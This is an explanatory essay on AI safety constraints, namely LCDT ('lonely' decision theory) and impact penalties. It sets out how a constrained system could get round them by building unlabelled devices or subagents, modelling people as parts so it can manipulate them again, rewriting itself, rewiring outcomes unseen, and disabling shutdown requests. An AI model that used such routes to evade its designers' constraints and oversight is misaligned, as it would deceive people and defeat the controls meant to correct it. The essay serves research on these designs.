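# Building subagents and tools to get around limits on influencing agents

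## How a system can be cut off from influencing agents, and the ways around it

An influence-severing constraint is a design rule that requires an AI system to compare possible plans as if its own actions had no effect on what agents decide. An agent here is anything that makes choices, including people, other AI systems and usually the system itself at a later time. AI safety researchers have proposed such rules mainly to protect against deception and manipulation. A related group of proposals doesn't change the system's predictions but penalizes it for gaining power. Designers must define what counts as an agent for the first approach, and where the system's own power ends for the second. In either case, the system may score better by exploiting a mistake in the definition than by behaving as they intended.

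Suppose a system needs to get through a closed door, and a person standing next to the door would open it on request. An unconstrained system would ask, because asking takes little effort. Under the constraint, the system plans as if the request made no difference to what the person does, so asking has no value. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an online essay that proposes a constraint of this kind, gives this case as one of the constraint's drawbacks. A motor fitted to the door makes no choices, so the system's predictions about it stay accurate. Building a motor therefore keeps its full value, and the constrained system does that instead of asking.

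A door motor is unobjectionable. But the same reasoning applies wherever the easiest way to get something done is through a person, and the machine that replaces the person may have to be much more capable than a motor.

### Causal models and decision nodes

Proposals of this kind describe the world with a causal model, in which variables are joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that changing A changes B. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three variables. A recommender system chooses a post, D, which is either political or apolitical. The post affects the user's opinion, O (D → O), and both the post and the opinion affect the user's clicks, U (D → U and O → U).

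Opinion and clicks each have a function that computes their value from the variables with arrows into them, plus some randomness for whatever the model leaves out. D is a decision node, which means it has no function until a person or a learning algorithm picks one. U is a utility node, which represents the quantity that the recommender's choices maximise.

An intervention, written do(O = calm), replaces the function for opinion with a constant. The user stays calm whatever the post was, and the usual function still determines clicks. Since the constant doesn't depend on any other variable, the intervention removes the arrows into O.

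For example, suppose an apolitical post leaves the user calm and gets a click 40% of the time. A political post always agitates the user, and agitated users click on political posts 60% of the time, while calm users would do so only 30% of the time. With an accurate model, the recommender chooses the political post because it expects a 60% click rate instead of 40%. If it plans as if the user will stay calm whatever it shows, it expects only 30% for the political post and chooses the apolitical one. The two cases differ only in the planning model, and a political post would still agitate the user in both.

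Everitt and colleagues prove that the structure of any single-decision model allows an incentive to control a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. They call this an instrumental control incentive. Breaking the path on either side of X removes the incentive. For the recommender, they break the path between the user's opinion and utility by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, so that shifting the user's opinion no longer increases its reward.

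D is the only decision node in this diagram. The modeller represented the user's opinion as an ordinary variable, even though the user is a person who chooses what to click on. That is reasonable for the diagram's purpose, but it means that a rule such as "ignore your effect on other agents' decisions" would protect nobody here.

### Why designers want to cut the link

Deceiving people benefits a system only if it changes what they do, so a system that gains nothing from changing what people do has no incentive to deceive them.

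*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* says that deception is hard to forbid directly because nobody has a definition precise enough to rule it out and leave everything else alone. The essay therefore aims to rule out a broader class of behaviour that contains deception and is easier to describe. This class includes harmless influence as well as the harmful kind. In the discussion beneath the essay, a defender of the idea adds that the resulting system may well behave badly, but it has no reason to hide this during training, so developers would see the fault and could correct it before release.

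*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) focuses on protecting "delicate" parts of the world, meaning those that are hard to write down a reward for and that deliberate action can easily damage. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Rewarding a recommender for producing the right beliefs would be a bad idea even if its designers knew how, and it seems safer for the recommender to have no incentive to influence political beliefs at all.

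### Severing links and penalising power

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to control something from training it to leave that thing unchanged. In their toy example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push that person into the river.

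An ordinary score-maximiser barges the person out of the way, takes the short path and scores 10. Farquhar and colleagues instead have the agent optimise the score it would get if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Barging can't clear the path in that hypothetical, so the agent goes the long way and scores 1. They then add a one-in-ten chance of a random action at each step, which means the agent sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. The agent still never barges in order to get past, but when an accident clears the way, its objective lets it take the short path.

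In the severing family of methods, the system's planning model is deliberately wrong at one point, and the system optimises as if the model were right. Several older proposals follow this pattern, including one by Taylor from 2016, in which a system maximises some quantity while ignoring any effect that passes through a chosen channel.

In a world this small, a fine of 11 points for barging would work just as well, since it turns the 10 into −1. The penalty family extends the fine to effects nobody listed in advance. The planning model stays accurate, and the system maximises its ordinary reward minus a weighted penalty. The penalty comes from an impact measure, which compares the actual state of the world with a baseline, such as how the world would be if the system had done nothing. One well-known version, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises changes in the system's ability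 to pursue other goals, a rough measure of its power.

Cutting a system off from influencing agents requires a way to distinguish agents from everything else. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* assumes a world model in which agents are already labelled, and acknowledges that its guarantees don't hold without those labels. Hand-drawn diagrams include them, but learned models may not. One commenter on the essay points out that a single variable in a learned model might represent a whole chunk of the surroundings, including vases, conveyor belts and people. It is not obvious whether that variable should count as an agent's decision.

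Penalties on power measure what the system itself could do, so they need a line between the system and everybody else. If the system builds a helper, or subagent, someone has to decide whether the subagent's power counts as the system's. One could try to recognise subagents and include their power in the measurement. In *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong says that recognising subagents in general is an unsolved problem, and he suspects it is unsolvable.

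Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, constructs goals under which an AI system accepts correction from its developers, and aims for this property to pass to any new agents the system has an incentive to create. The definition takes as given a set of actions that create agents without the property, but it does not say how to identify those actions.

### Four ways around the line

A system can build a tool that the classification rule, the procedure for deciding which parts of the model are labeled as agents, misses. The door motor is such a tool. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* gives a more ambitious example, a paperclip factory. The constrained system may start a long plan like this if no agent is on the causal path between its action and the payoff, and if its fixed estimate of its own later behavior has it continuing the work. A tool helps the system by replacing people, but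 it does not restore the system's influence over them. If the system uses a loudspeaker to reach a listener, the path still ends at the listener's decision, and a rule that cuts the last link into every decision cuts that link too.

The rule can also miss an agent without anybody building anything, if the model describes the agent as parts. A footnote in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms to distinguish a plain causal graph, which can take a "physical stance" towards a system, from a diagram with decisions and utilities, which can take an "intentional stance". A description of a person as nerves and muscles may predict them very well, but it contains no decision node for the rule to find. One commenter on the LCDT essay imagines a system reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but that it has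 found "inputs to deterministic biological neural nets" that bring about what it wants. This looks worse than the motor, because the system can again manipulate people freely and the rule has nothing to cut.

A system can also get around these limits by changing itself. Influence-severing rules usually treat the system's own later choices as decisions that it cannot affect, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself. The same commenter points out that changing a few logic gates in the system's processor would also alter its later behaviour, and a logic gate does not look much like a decision. Freezing the system so that it stops learning may also take its later choices outside the rule, because *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition under which a trained policy that has stopped learning is generally not an agent. Self-modification can get around power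 penalties too. The essay *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot on a grid that must pass a button without gaining power over it. If the robot first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk straight past the button without its measured power ever rising.

A system can also hand power to a separate agent. In the same essay, the robot builds a second robot that makes the trip in its place. The penalty measures only what the original robot could do, and the original has stayed at home. But if the original could order the second robot to press the button, the second robot's position would count as the original's own power. The workaround therefore requires a second robot that would not obey that order. The delegate doesn't need to be intelligent, and even a boulder rolling the right way would avoid the penalty for the same reason.

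The two families have nearly opposite gaps, and patching one does not obviously help with the other. Under a severing rule, the system has little reason to build a delegate that it recognises as an agent, because it cannot plan on changing what the delegate decides. The danger comes from things too simple to be recognised as agents. Under a power penalty, the robot gains nothing from a tool it steers, because anything the tool can do counts as something the robot can do. The danger there comes from things too independent to count as part of the robot.

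All four routes come from thought experiments, small artificial worlds and mathematical arguments. This evidence shows that the designs have gaps, but not that a trained system would find them.

### Evasion with and without intent

Most of these cases can arise without the system resenting its constraint or looking for a loophole.

Deliberate evasion would require the system to represent the rule and to choose an action because of how it affects the label the rule assigns. In a causal model, a path would have to run from the decision through that label to utility. Defenders of the LCDT essay describe a procedure with no such path. The system draws its causal graph with the agents tagged, cuts the links from its decision to those agents, and only then chooses, so its choice cannot change the tags. It still chooses the door motor because that plan scores highest, and it never has to consider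 why asking scored so badly.

Hudson gives an example of this with no agents to classify. A robot heads for a target and must cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere in the room disables such requests. By default, the robot walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designers forbid refusal, the best plan is to detour and press the button. If they reward acceptance instead, the best plan is to trigger requests on purpose. The robot runs the same maximisation each time, but the designers have changed the scores.

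Power penalties are a less clear case. The penalty is part of the score, so the system has an incentive to lower it. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, one version of the robot programs its delegate to stand still for two turns and then act freely, because the penalty is computed as if the robot would by then be heading for the button. It is hard to call this anything but evasion, though a system simply maximising reward minus penalty would do the same.

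This distinction matters because inspecting the system's reasoning can reveal a plan to defeat a rule, but a plan to fit a motor to a door looks like a sensible way to open the door. Fixing the second problem requires a better classification rule.

A system can also influence agents without having an incentive to. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their criterion. Farquhar and colleagues found them in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive to shift users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A commenter on the LCDT essay raises the same worry about building agents, which a system might do without aiming to, as a by-product of making some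 other component more useful.

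## An agent that ignores its effect on other agents

In 2021, Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed an influence-severing constraint precise enough to calculate with. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* presents this "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT) as a small change to causal decision theory (CDT). A CDT agent intervenes on its own decision in a causal model, works out what each option would lead to, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An LCDT agent does the same after deleting some of the arrows in the model.

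"Myopic" here describes a system that doesn't plan ahead. Shimi and Hubinger wanted a useful form of myopia because deception that isn't obvious usually takes planning, with the system behaving well now to gain something later. A time limit would be the simplest form, but they have no idea how to set it. A system with a very short horizon may be too incompetent to be useful, and a long horizon allows deception. LCDT has no time limit, so the system can plan a century ahead as long as the plan doesn't work by changing what some agent decides.

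### How an LCDT agent decides

The agent starts with a causal model whose decision nodes are already labeled. It traces every path from its own decision to any other decision node and deletes the last arrow on each path. Suppose a spoken request leads to a sound, the sound to a person's choice, and the choice to a door. The agent deletes the arrow from the sound to the choice and keeps the others. It treats its own later decisions the same way as other people's.

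The model still needs a probability for what the person will do. To get one, the agent uses a fixed prior over its own action, which is a set of probabilities for what it will do that stays the same while it compares its options. It then averages the person's responses over this prior. If π(a) is the prior probability of action a, the probability that the person makes choice d becomes

P*(d) = Σₐ π(a) · P(d | do(a)).

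This number doesn't depend on which action the agent is considering. It is as if the person had already formed an expectation about the agent and would act on it whatever the agent did. With these numbers, the agent chooses as a CDT agent would.

Shimi and Hubinger don't say how to calculate the prior, and they point out that it makes no difference in their test problems. The prior matters only if the agent can affect some later node along a path with no other agent on it, and a second agent downstream of the first also affects that node. This is common outside toy problems, for example when either a motor or a person can open a door.

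The prior also determines how far ahead the system plans on its own behalf. One commenter suggests a prior under which the system expects to do nothing after the present moment. Such a system would never take the first step of a long plan, because it wouldn't expect to take the second. But it also wouldn't gather information or think a problem through in stages, since these are long plans too.

### What the cut was meant to achieve

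Shimi and Hubinger test decision theories on small problems that reward deception. In one, the agent earns a point in each round before the last for matching a person's action, which it can predict. A match in the last round is worth more. If the agent has failed to match in every earlier round, the person copies its final action, so a match is certain. Otherwise, the person picks one of two actions at random.

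Suppose there are ten rounds and the last match is worth 30 points. An agent that matches whenever it can earns 9 points and then has an even chance of 30, for an average of 24. An agent that deliberately fails the first nine rounds earns 30, so CDT recommends failing. An LCDT agent ignores the effect of the early rounds on the person's final choice, so it sees no benefit in giving up the early points and matches whenever it can.

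Another problem is closer to the worry about AI training. The agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer checks its action, or in deployment, where nobody does. Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the game, while defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating takes the agent to the next stage, and it earns nothing if it cooperates at every stage. With one training stage followed by one deployment stage, an agent that always defects earns 1 point. An agent that cooperates with probability 3/8 at each stage averages about 1.56, because it sometimes gets past the overseer and then defects.

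An LCDT agent always defects. It plans as if its action had no effect on the overseer, so it is indifferent between its options in training and prefers to defect in deployment. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because an agent that defects in deployment will also have defected in training, where developers can catch it.

Ignoring its effect on other agents becomes a problem when an agent needs somebody's approval. Shimi and Hubinger compare two versions of a task, both of which give a score of 1 for the action the designers want and 0 for the other. If a program calculates the score directly, the LCDT agent chooses the right action. If a person scores the agent's answer, the agent is indifferent, because it plans as if its answer couldn't change the score the person gives. The versions differ only in that the second has a labelled decision node on the path to the score.

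For this reason, Shimi and Hubinger don't expect LCDT agents to be much use working alongside people. They would instead use these agents to simulate other systems, such as HCH. In HCH, an idealised process, a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. An LCDT agent can match HCH's output without influencing anybody, but it is less clear whether it can run the simulation without creating agents inside it.

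### Why it has no reason to rewrite itself

Several of the test problems let the agent choose which algorithm it will run later. In the simplest cases, this choice affects the outcome only through the agent's later decision, and LCDT deletes the arrow from the choice to that decision. The agent therefore expects the same result whether or not it rewrites itself. Shimi and Hubinger assume that an indifferent agent will do whatever takes the least effort, so it would leave itself unchanged.

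CDT doesn't offer this protection. If a CDT agent has to imitate HCH and can rewrite its internal model of HCH, it changes the model to make it easier to predict. Shimi and Hubinger also considered a weaker version of LCDT that cuts off influence only after it has passed through one decision node. An agent using that version rewrites itself in every problem that allows it, except the most basic imitation task.

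A commenter on the LCDT essay objects that any system clever enough to build a causal model would notice that the deleted arrows belong in the model. Hubinger agrees that the system would know about them, because LCDT deletes arrows only when the system makes a choice, so it can keep learning how its actions affect people. But he argues that this knowledge gives it no reason to abandon LCDT. The system would use LCDT to decide whether to abandon it, and would therefore assume that rewriting itself has no effect on what it does later.

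This argument shows that the system gains nothing by changing its later decisions, but not that it would take care to preserve itself. Another commenter suggests that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space. The agent would count the extra space as a gain because disk space isn't a decision, and it would assume that its later self would still produce the same outputs after the deletion. Hubinger replies that such an agent would delete itself openly during training, where developers could correct it.

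The argument seems right for deletion, which is hard to miss, but it is less reassuring about smaller changes. If a change saved some memory and also happened to replace LCDT with another decision procedure, the agent would count the saving and ignore the replacement. The argument also requires the system's later choices to be labelled as an agent's, and they may not be if its policy has stopped learning.

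### Planning with a model that is wrong on purpose

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a broader family of designs that work this way. A counterfactual planner models a world that differs from the real one, finds the action that would do best in that world, and then performs the same action in reality. Holtman introduces the idea with a game in which a player adds the numbers on a green die and a red die. In the counterfactual version, the red die has a six on every side, which clearly specifies a different game even though it is wrong about the real one.

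Holtman uses causal models mainly as specifications for agents, which helps to answer the worry that a clever system would correct the missing arrows. An LCDT agent's designers have told it to learn about the world with one model and score plans with another. More evidence could correct a mistaken belief about the agent's influence on people, but it doesn't change that instruction.

In a comment on the LCDT essay, Holtman classifies LCDT as a counterfactual planner and compares it with his own designs. LCDT edits the decisions of every labelled agent that the system could influence. Holtman's main designs edit only the system's compute core, the part that calculates its actions, so that it runs different software in the planning world. This approach doesn't need a list of all the agents in the world, but the designers still have to specify where the core is.

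Holtman also thinks that his planning worlds make more sense than LCDT's. A computer running different software is easy to imagine, but LCDT can produce much stranger predictions. In a commenter's example, a person flying a kite can move it left or right, or gesture angrily if somebody burns it. An LCDT agent that considers burning the kite can't let this change its prediction of what the person will do. It predicts that the kite will be gone but the person will probably still be making the motions of steering it, which Holtman pictures as somebody miming with a rope attached to nothing.

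A causal model always returns a score, so a prediction like this doesn't crash the system. Holtman worries that the score may be meaningless, and the resulting action inappropriate or even dangerous. The commenter adds that, for a tiny gain elsewhere, an LCDT agent would accept any amount of harm that affects its score only through people's reactions. If burning the kite produced a little useful heat, the agent wouldn't count the owner's anger as a reason against burning it. Hubinger is willing to accept the incoherence, again because he has simulation in mind.

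Holtman suggests that designers could adjust the prior to trade off protection against manipulation with competence at ordinary tasks. His example is a football-playing agent that shoots better to the left, facing a goalkeeper who has learned this from earlier shots. An accurate prior could lead the agent to surprise the goalkeeper by shooting right. With a random prior, the goalkeeper in the planning model would have no expectation for the agent to exploit. Holtman first proposed this for a single shot, but accepted the correction that if the goalkeeper has to move before the ball does, the shot can't influence the goalkeeper's choice, so LCDT has no causal link to cut.

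### A worked example with a door

The figures here are invented to illustrate the effect on building things.

An open door gives the agent a utility of 1. A person standing nearby opens it with probability 0.9 if the agent asks and 0.05 if it doesn't, and asking reduces the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent can also build a delegate that opens the door with probability 0.99, which reduces its utility by 0.2. The classification rule labels the delegate as an agent. Alternatively, the agent can build a device that opens the door with probability 0.95 and isn't labeled as an agent, which reduces its utility by 0.4. The agent's fixed prior assigns probability 0.2 to asking and 0 to building the delegate.

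The LCDT agent first calculates the probability that the person will open the door, which is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, and uses this figure for every option. It expects no help from the delegate, even if it builds one, because under its prior there won't be one. It predicts the device's behaviour correctly because the device isn't a decision node. If the device fails, the person may still open the door, so the door opens with probability 1 − 0.05 × 0.78, or about 0.96. Subtracting the cost leaves 0.56.

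| Option | Cost | Value under CDT | Value under LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Ask the person | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Build the labelled delegate | 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Build the unlabelled device | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

A CDT agent asks the person. An LCDT agent builds the device, which CDT ranks third.

The delegate uses fewer resources and is more reliable than the device, and LCDT ranks it lower only because it is labelled an agent. If the classification rule missed the delegate, its value under LCDT would rise from 0.02 to 0.79. LCDT therefore rewards capability in anything the rule doesn't label an agent, not just in modest tools like door motors. For a difficult task, the best unlabelled option may be something that a better rule would have labelled an agent.

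The result depends on the prior. If the prior probability of asking were above about 0.62, the LCDT agent would do nothing. It would plan as if it had probably asked, and so would expect the person to open the door. In reality it hasn't asked, and the person opens the door only one time in twenty. Depending on the prior, a constraint like this can either make a system useless or lead it to build things.

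There is also an important limit on what the agent can gain from tools. Suppose that it could pay 0.05 for a machine that talks the person into opening the door and succeeds 99% of the time. Under CDT this would be the best option of all, worth 0.94. Under LCDT it is worth 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.17, which is less than doing nothing. As with the loudspeaker, LCDT deletes the last arrow into the person's decision, however many machines come before it. (The agent could still gain by changing what the person's choice does, since that path goes around the decision.)

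### Describing a person, or oneself, as parts

This limit holds only if the agent's model labels the person as an agent. Shimi and Hubinger give the example of a detailed mechanical model of a human in which no single component is an agent. They accept that LCDT would not stop an agent with such a model from deceiving the human.

Suppose the model in the door example replaces the person's choice with a chain of ordinary variables for the ear, the brain and the arm. The path then has no decision node, so LCDT deletes nothing. Asking is again worth 0.80, and the persuasion machine 0.94. If lying to the person would work better than asking honestly, the agent will lie.

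The same thing can happen with the system's own later behaviour, as in the logic gate example. If the model represents the gates in the system's processor as hardware rather than as part of a decision, changing them can be worthwhile. Hubinger's argument that an LCDT agent would never choose to rewrite itself then no longer holds, because it depends on every rewrite affecting the outcome through a labelled decision.

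The commenter who raised the logic gates also proposes a statistical route. A system might notice that when agents like itself took a certain action in the past, people responded in a certain way 90% of the time, and plan on that basis even though it "can't" influence anyone. This objection is weaker than the logic-gate example. The system may well learn the correlation, but a correct implementation of LCDT deletes the corresponding arrow before it chooses. The logic-gate example works even against a correct implementation if the description has the wrong labels.

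*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* gives some reasons to think a system could learn the right labels. Agency might be a natural concept that any good model of the world picks up by default. Language models seem especially likely to learn it, because so much of the text they predict is about agents and what they want. The commenter argues that the constraint won't last because agency is so natural to learn, but a reply in the discussion says this also makes accurate labels more likely.

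But learning the concept of an agent isn't quite enough. A person can know what an agent is and still think of somebody's knee as a hinge. A capable system will probably have several descriptions of the same human, and LCDT needs it to use the one with the decision node whenever it plans. Defenders of the proposal recognise this and want the system to know when it is splitting an agent into parts, and to go on planning as if it couldn't influence the whole, but they don't have a method for making it do so.

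Shimi and Hubinger also suggest training the system to imitate how people attribute agency. People tend to see agents where there are none, so a system that copied them would label too many things as agents. This would help with borderline cases, but it can also stop the agent from acting. If the rule labelled the door-opening device as an agent and the prior assigned it no chance of existing, the device's value under LCDT would fall from 0.56 to −0.18, so the agent would do nothing and the door would usually stay closed. A system that treated enough of its surroundings as agents could plan to change very little.

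Holtman is less worried about labeling mistakes. If one variable covers both people and conveyor belts, he suggests splitting it. He also argues that even imperfect labels would suppress some kinds of deceptive manipulation. He imagines a system near human bystanders that gets its reward from a sensor. If the model labels the bystanders as agents, the system loses much of its incentive to trick them into helping, but it can still respond to its reward.

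This is a good argument for the people who have labels. An LCDT agent gains nothing by manipulating someone its model labels with a decision node, even if the model has missed somebody else. But the agent chooses the best plan available across the whole model. If the rule labels 99 people correctly and describes the hundredth as a collection of parts, manipulating that person may become the most valuable thing the agent can do. The benefit of imperfect labels therefore depends on how useful the missed cases are to the system, as well as how many there are.

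### Later discussion

Most of the discussion of LCDT took place soon after its publication. The essay's web page lists posts and comments that link to it, and none are dated between February 2023 and January 2026. The only later entries are a comment from January 2026 and a post from April 2026.

Redwood Research's April post *Recursive forecasting* is about getting long-range predictions from a model that optimizes only for its near-term score. Developers would ask the model to predict what it will predict at the next time step, reward it for being right, and repeat this until the event happens. One problem is that a forecast can affect the event. A published election forecast might change how people vote, so a model could score well by making self-fulfilling predictions.

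Redwood Research mentions LCDT as one possible solution, since an LCDT forecaster would ignore the effect of its predictions on other agents, but adds that LCDT models have their own problems and would need at least some modification for this use. LCDT suits forecasting better than it suited the door example, because a forecaster can do its job without changing anybody's decision. It would have no incentive to pick the forecast that sways voters in a convenient direction. Its forecast could still be wrong if publishing it changed enough votes, because the forecaster would have ignored that effect.

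## Changing what a person's choice does

LCDT removes an agent's reasons to change what people decide, but not its reasons to change what those decisions lead to. A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* gives the example of a person who is about to press one of two buttons. The agent plans as if it can't affect which button the person presses, but it can still swap the wires so that each button does what the other used to do.

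In the causal model, the person's button press and the agent's rewiring both have arrows into a third variable, the result of the press. LCDT cuts any path from the agent to the press, but it leaves the path from the agent to the wiring in place because that path doesn't end at a decision.

### The value of a swap

In this invented example, the person presses A with probability 0.8, and the agent gains 1 from the outcome initially wired to B. Rewiring reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1. Its expected payoff is 0.2 if it leaves the wires alone and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if it swaps them, because pressing A then produces the outcome it wants.

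The person can't see the wires, so the swap doesn't affect the press and there is no link between the two to cut. A CDT agent would calculate the same two values and make the same swap.

Swapping the wires is worthwhile for the agent only if the person is fairly predictable. If they press A with probability p, swapping is worth p − 0.1 and leaving the wires alone is worth 1 − p, so the agent swaps when p is above 0.55. But the agent may not need to predict the person's choice. If it could connect both buttons to B's outcome with the same 0.1 deduction, that would be worth 0.9 whichever button the person pressed.

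The commenter calls a device like this a "post-action-adaptor". It takes whatever the person chose and turns it into something else. If g(d) is the outcome that the device produces from choice d, u is the agent's utility and c(g) is the cost of the device, the agent's plan is worth

V(g) = Σ_d P*(d) · u(g(d)) − c(g).

LCDT holds the probabilities P*(d) of the person's choices fixed but leaves the agent free to choose g, which determines what each choice does. An email assistant that edits messages after the user clicks "send" could choose g, as could a program that carries out instructions or counts votes.

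In the door example, the motor replaced a person, and the persuasion machine gained nothing because it worked through the person's decision. An adaptor lets the person decide and then makes use of the decision. It works even when every label is correct. The person has a decision node and the wires are just wires, so a better classification rule would not remove the incentive to build one.

### Whether anybody would notice

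According to a reply defending LCDT, the swap is open misbehaviour rather than deception. The agent assumes its actions won't affect an observer, so it has no reason to hide the wires. Developers should therefore see the swap during training, just as they would see an LCDT agent defect in front of an overseer.

Suppose the person will certainly notice an open swap and press the other button to compensate. For another 0.05, the agent can fit a cover that hides the new wiring. The agent's prior gives no weight to swapping.

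| Option | Value under CDT | Value under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the wires alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Swap them openly | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Swap them and fit the cover | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The CDT agent gives up 0.05 to use the cover because an open swap would fail. The LCDT agent ignores the link from the wiring to the press, so it expects no benefit from the cover and swaps the wires in plain view. The defence of LCDT is right on this point.

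The commenter had anticipated this answer and worried that developers who repeatedly correct the swaps they catch and carry on training will remove the ones they notice and keep the ones they don't. Say there are 20 profitable swaps and the developers can spot 18 of them. After enough corrections, the agent uses one of the other two, and nobody sees it even though the agent never tried to hide anything.

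The commenter also points out that an agent with no reason to hide a swap has no reason to reveal it either. If the easiest place to rewire the buttons is inside a closed panel, an LCDT agent will rewire them there.

LCDT's defender acknowledges that this is a real difficulty, and a general one. LCDT is only meant to expose bad incentives, and the defender doesn't know how developers should remove them. This seems a fair division of labour, but it makes the guarantee weaker than it first appears. An LCDT agent doesn't try to hide its swaps, but what developers miss still depends on how well they can inspect the system. LCDT therefore helps with a pair of buttons, but probably helps less with a system whose adaptors are too complicated for anybody to check.

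### Extending the cut to consequences

The commenter suggests that the agent would have to plan as if it had no influence on other agents' decisions or on the *impact* of those decisions. This would work for the buttons, because the agent would plan as if the original wiring stayed in place. A swap would then be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the agent would leave the wires alone.

But the door motor also changes what a person's decision does. Before the agent builds the motor, the door stays closed if the person standing there decides not to open it, but afterwards it opens anyway. A causal model contains the same pattern in both cases, with a person's decision and the agent's device both affecting an outcome. If the agent had to ignore its effect on that outcome, the value of the door-opening device in the earlier example would fall to −0.18, as it does when the classification rule misclassifies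 the device as an agent.

Designers could instead model the person as choosing between outcomes rather than buttons. The person would then choose "what A does", and the agent would predict an 80% chance of that outcome whatever it did to the wires. This removes the agent's reason to swap them, but in its planning model, swapping the wires now somehow makes no difference. Joe Collman's objection to LCDT, in the same discussion, is about models like this.

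### The burnt kite

Collman's example is the kite-flyer from the previous section. The agent can remark on the lovely day or burn the kite. Burning it removes two of the person's three choices, rather than just making them less attractive, and leaves only the angry gesture.

Collman supposes that the agent's fixed prior gives a 10% chance of burning the kite. The agent therefore expects the person to have all three options with probability 0.9, and only the angry gesture with probability 0.1. If the person picks evenly among the options they have, the LCDT formula gives a 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 chance that they will steer the kite. The agent must use this figure even when it considers burning the kite, although the same model predicts that there would then be no kite to steer.

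According to Collman, an LCDT agent can consistently ignore its effect on how a person chooses from a given set of options. It only has to assume something odd about the person's thinking, such as that they won't react to what they have seen. But it can't consistently ignore its effect on which options the person has, since these are facts about the world, such as whether there is a kite to fly.

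He then generalises from the kite:

1. In any plausible model of the real world, an action with any consequences at all changes the options that some agent will have later, if only very slightly.
2. An LCDT agent has to plan as if it changed no agent's options.
3. A consistent LCDT agent must therefore plan as if its actions had no consequences.

By this argument, the agent either believes that it is powerless or uses an inconsistent model. Collman illustrates the inconsistent model with an agent that is 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the person is still flying it.

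### Does the inconsistency matter?

Shimi agrees that an LCDT agent can't plan on influencing other agents at all, but he doesn't accept that its model is incoherent. The agent chooses using only the edited model, and nothing in that model shows that an arrow is missing. In a later reply to Holtman, Collman accepts that such a model is coherent on its own terms. He uses "incoherent" to mean that the model doesn't correspond to any way the real world could be, because different parts of it give the kite different chances of existing.

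Another commenter tries to make sense of the agent's view by comparing it with the smoking lesion, a standard problem in decision theory. A lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, so smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. An LCDT agent might likewise accept that people with burnt kites don't steer them, but deny that burning the kite is the cause. This makes the agent's beliefs less absurd but doesn't improve its decisions. A causal decision theory gives no weight to a connection it regards as mere correlation, so the agent still plans as if the person will keep steering.

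Hubinger accepts the inconsistency but asks what harm it would lead an agent to do. Collman's main answers were the self-deletion and the disregard for people's reactions described in the previous section. The inconsistency can also lead the agent to work against its own goal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent gains 1 if the person steers the kite and 0.05 from the heat of a fire. Under LCDT, the agent values burning the kite at 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 and remarking on the weather at 0.6, so it burns the kite. It then gets only 0.05, whereas remarking on the weather would have given it about 0.67 on average.

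Another problem Collman found is that LCDT's answer can depend on how somebody drew the diagram. One diagram might make the kite's existence depend on whether anybody burned it, and another on whether its owner is able to fly it. These conditions are equivalent in the example, so an ordinary planner would get the same answer from either diagram. But LCDT cuts different arrows in each, so under LCDT, burning the kite destroys it in the first diagram but not in the second.

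He thinks the same is true of an agent that deletes itself to save disk space. If the diagram has an arrow directly from deletion to free space, deletion looks worthwhile. If the arrow goes through the space that the agent's later self takes up, and LCDT treats that as fixed, deletion gains nothing. Designers could therefore get opposite behaviour from two diagrams that both describe the facts correctly, and they couldn't tell from the agent's score alone which one to use.

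Holtman treats coherence as a matter of degree. He worries about meaningless scores partly because some of the model's functions may have been learned from data. A function that predicts the effect of pulling a kite string will have been trained on cases with a kite on the end. An LCDT planner may apply it to a pull on the string with no kite, a combination that never occurred in training, and the function will still return a number. Holtman doesn't regard every inaccuracy as a fault, because the right kind can suppress a dangerous incentive and leave an agent fairly good at its job.

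Collman's three-step argument seems right about consistent models. But it doesn't follow that LCDT would paralyse an agent, because LCDT as Shimi and Hubinger define it keeps most of the agent's effects and allows the contradiction. Nor does it follow that every prediction will be badly wrong. An action that lowers somebody's chance of having an option from 0.9 to 0.899 makes the model inconsistent but hardly changes the score. The larger errors come from actions that remove options outright, as burning the kite does. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action will tend to pick actions whose downsides its model leaves out, so these errors may matter more than their number suggests.

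### Collman's repair

Collman sketches a way to make the model consistent. The designers add a variable immediately after the agent's decision. This variable predicts which options other agents will have in future, and all the consequences of the agent's action run through it. The designers treat the variable as part of an agent, so LCDT cuts the arrow into it. The agent then works out everything else from a prediction that its action can't change.

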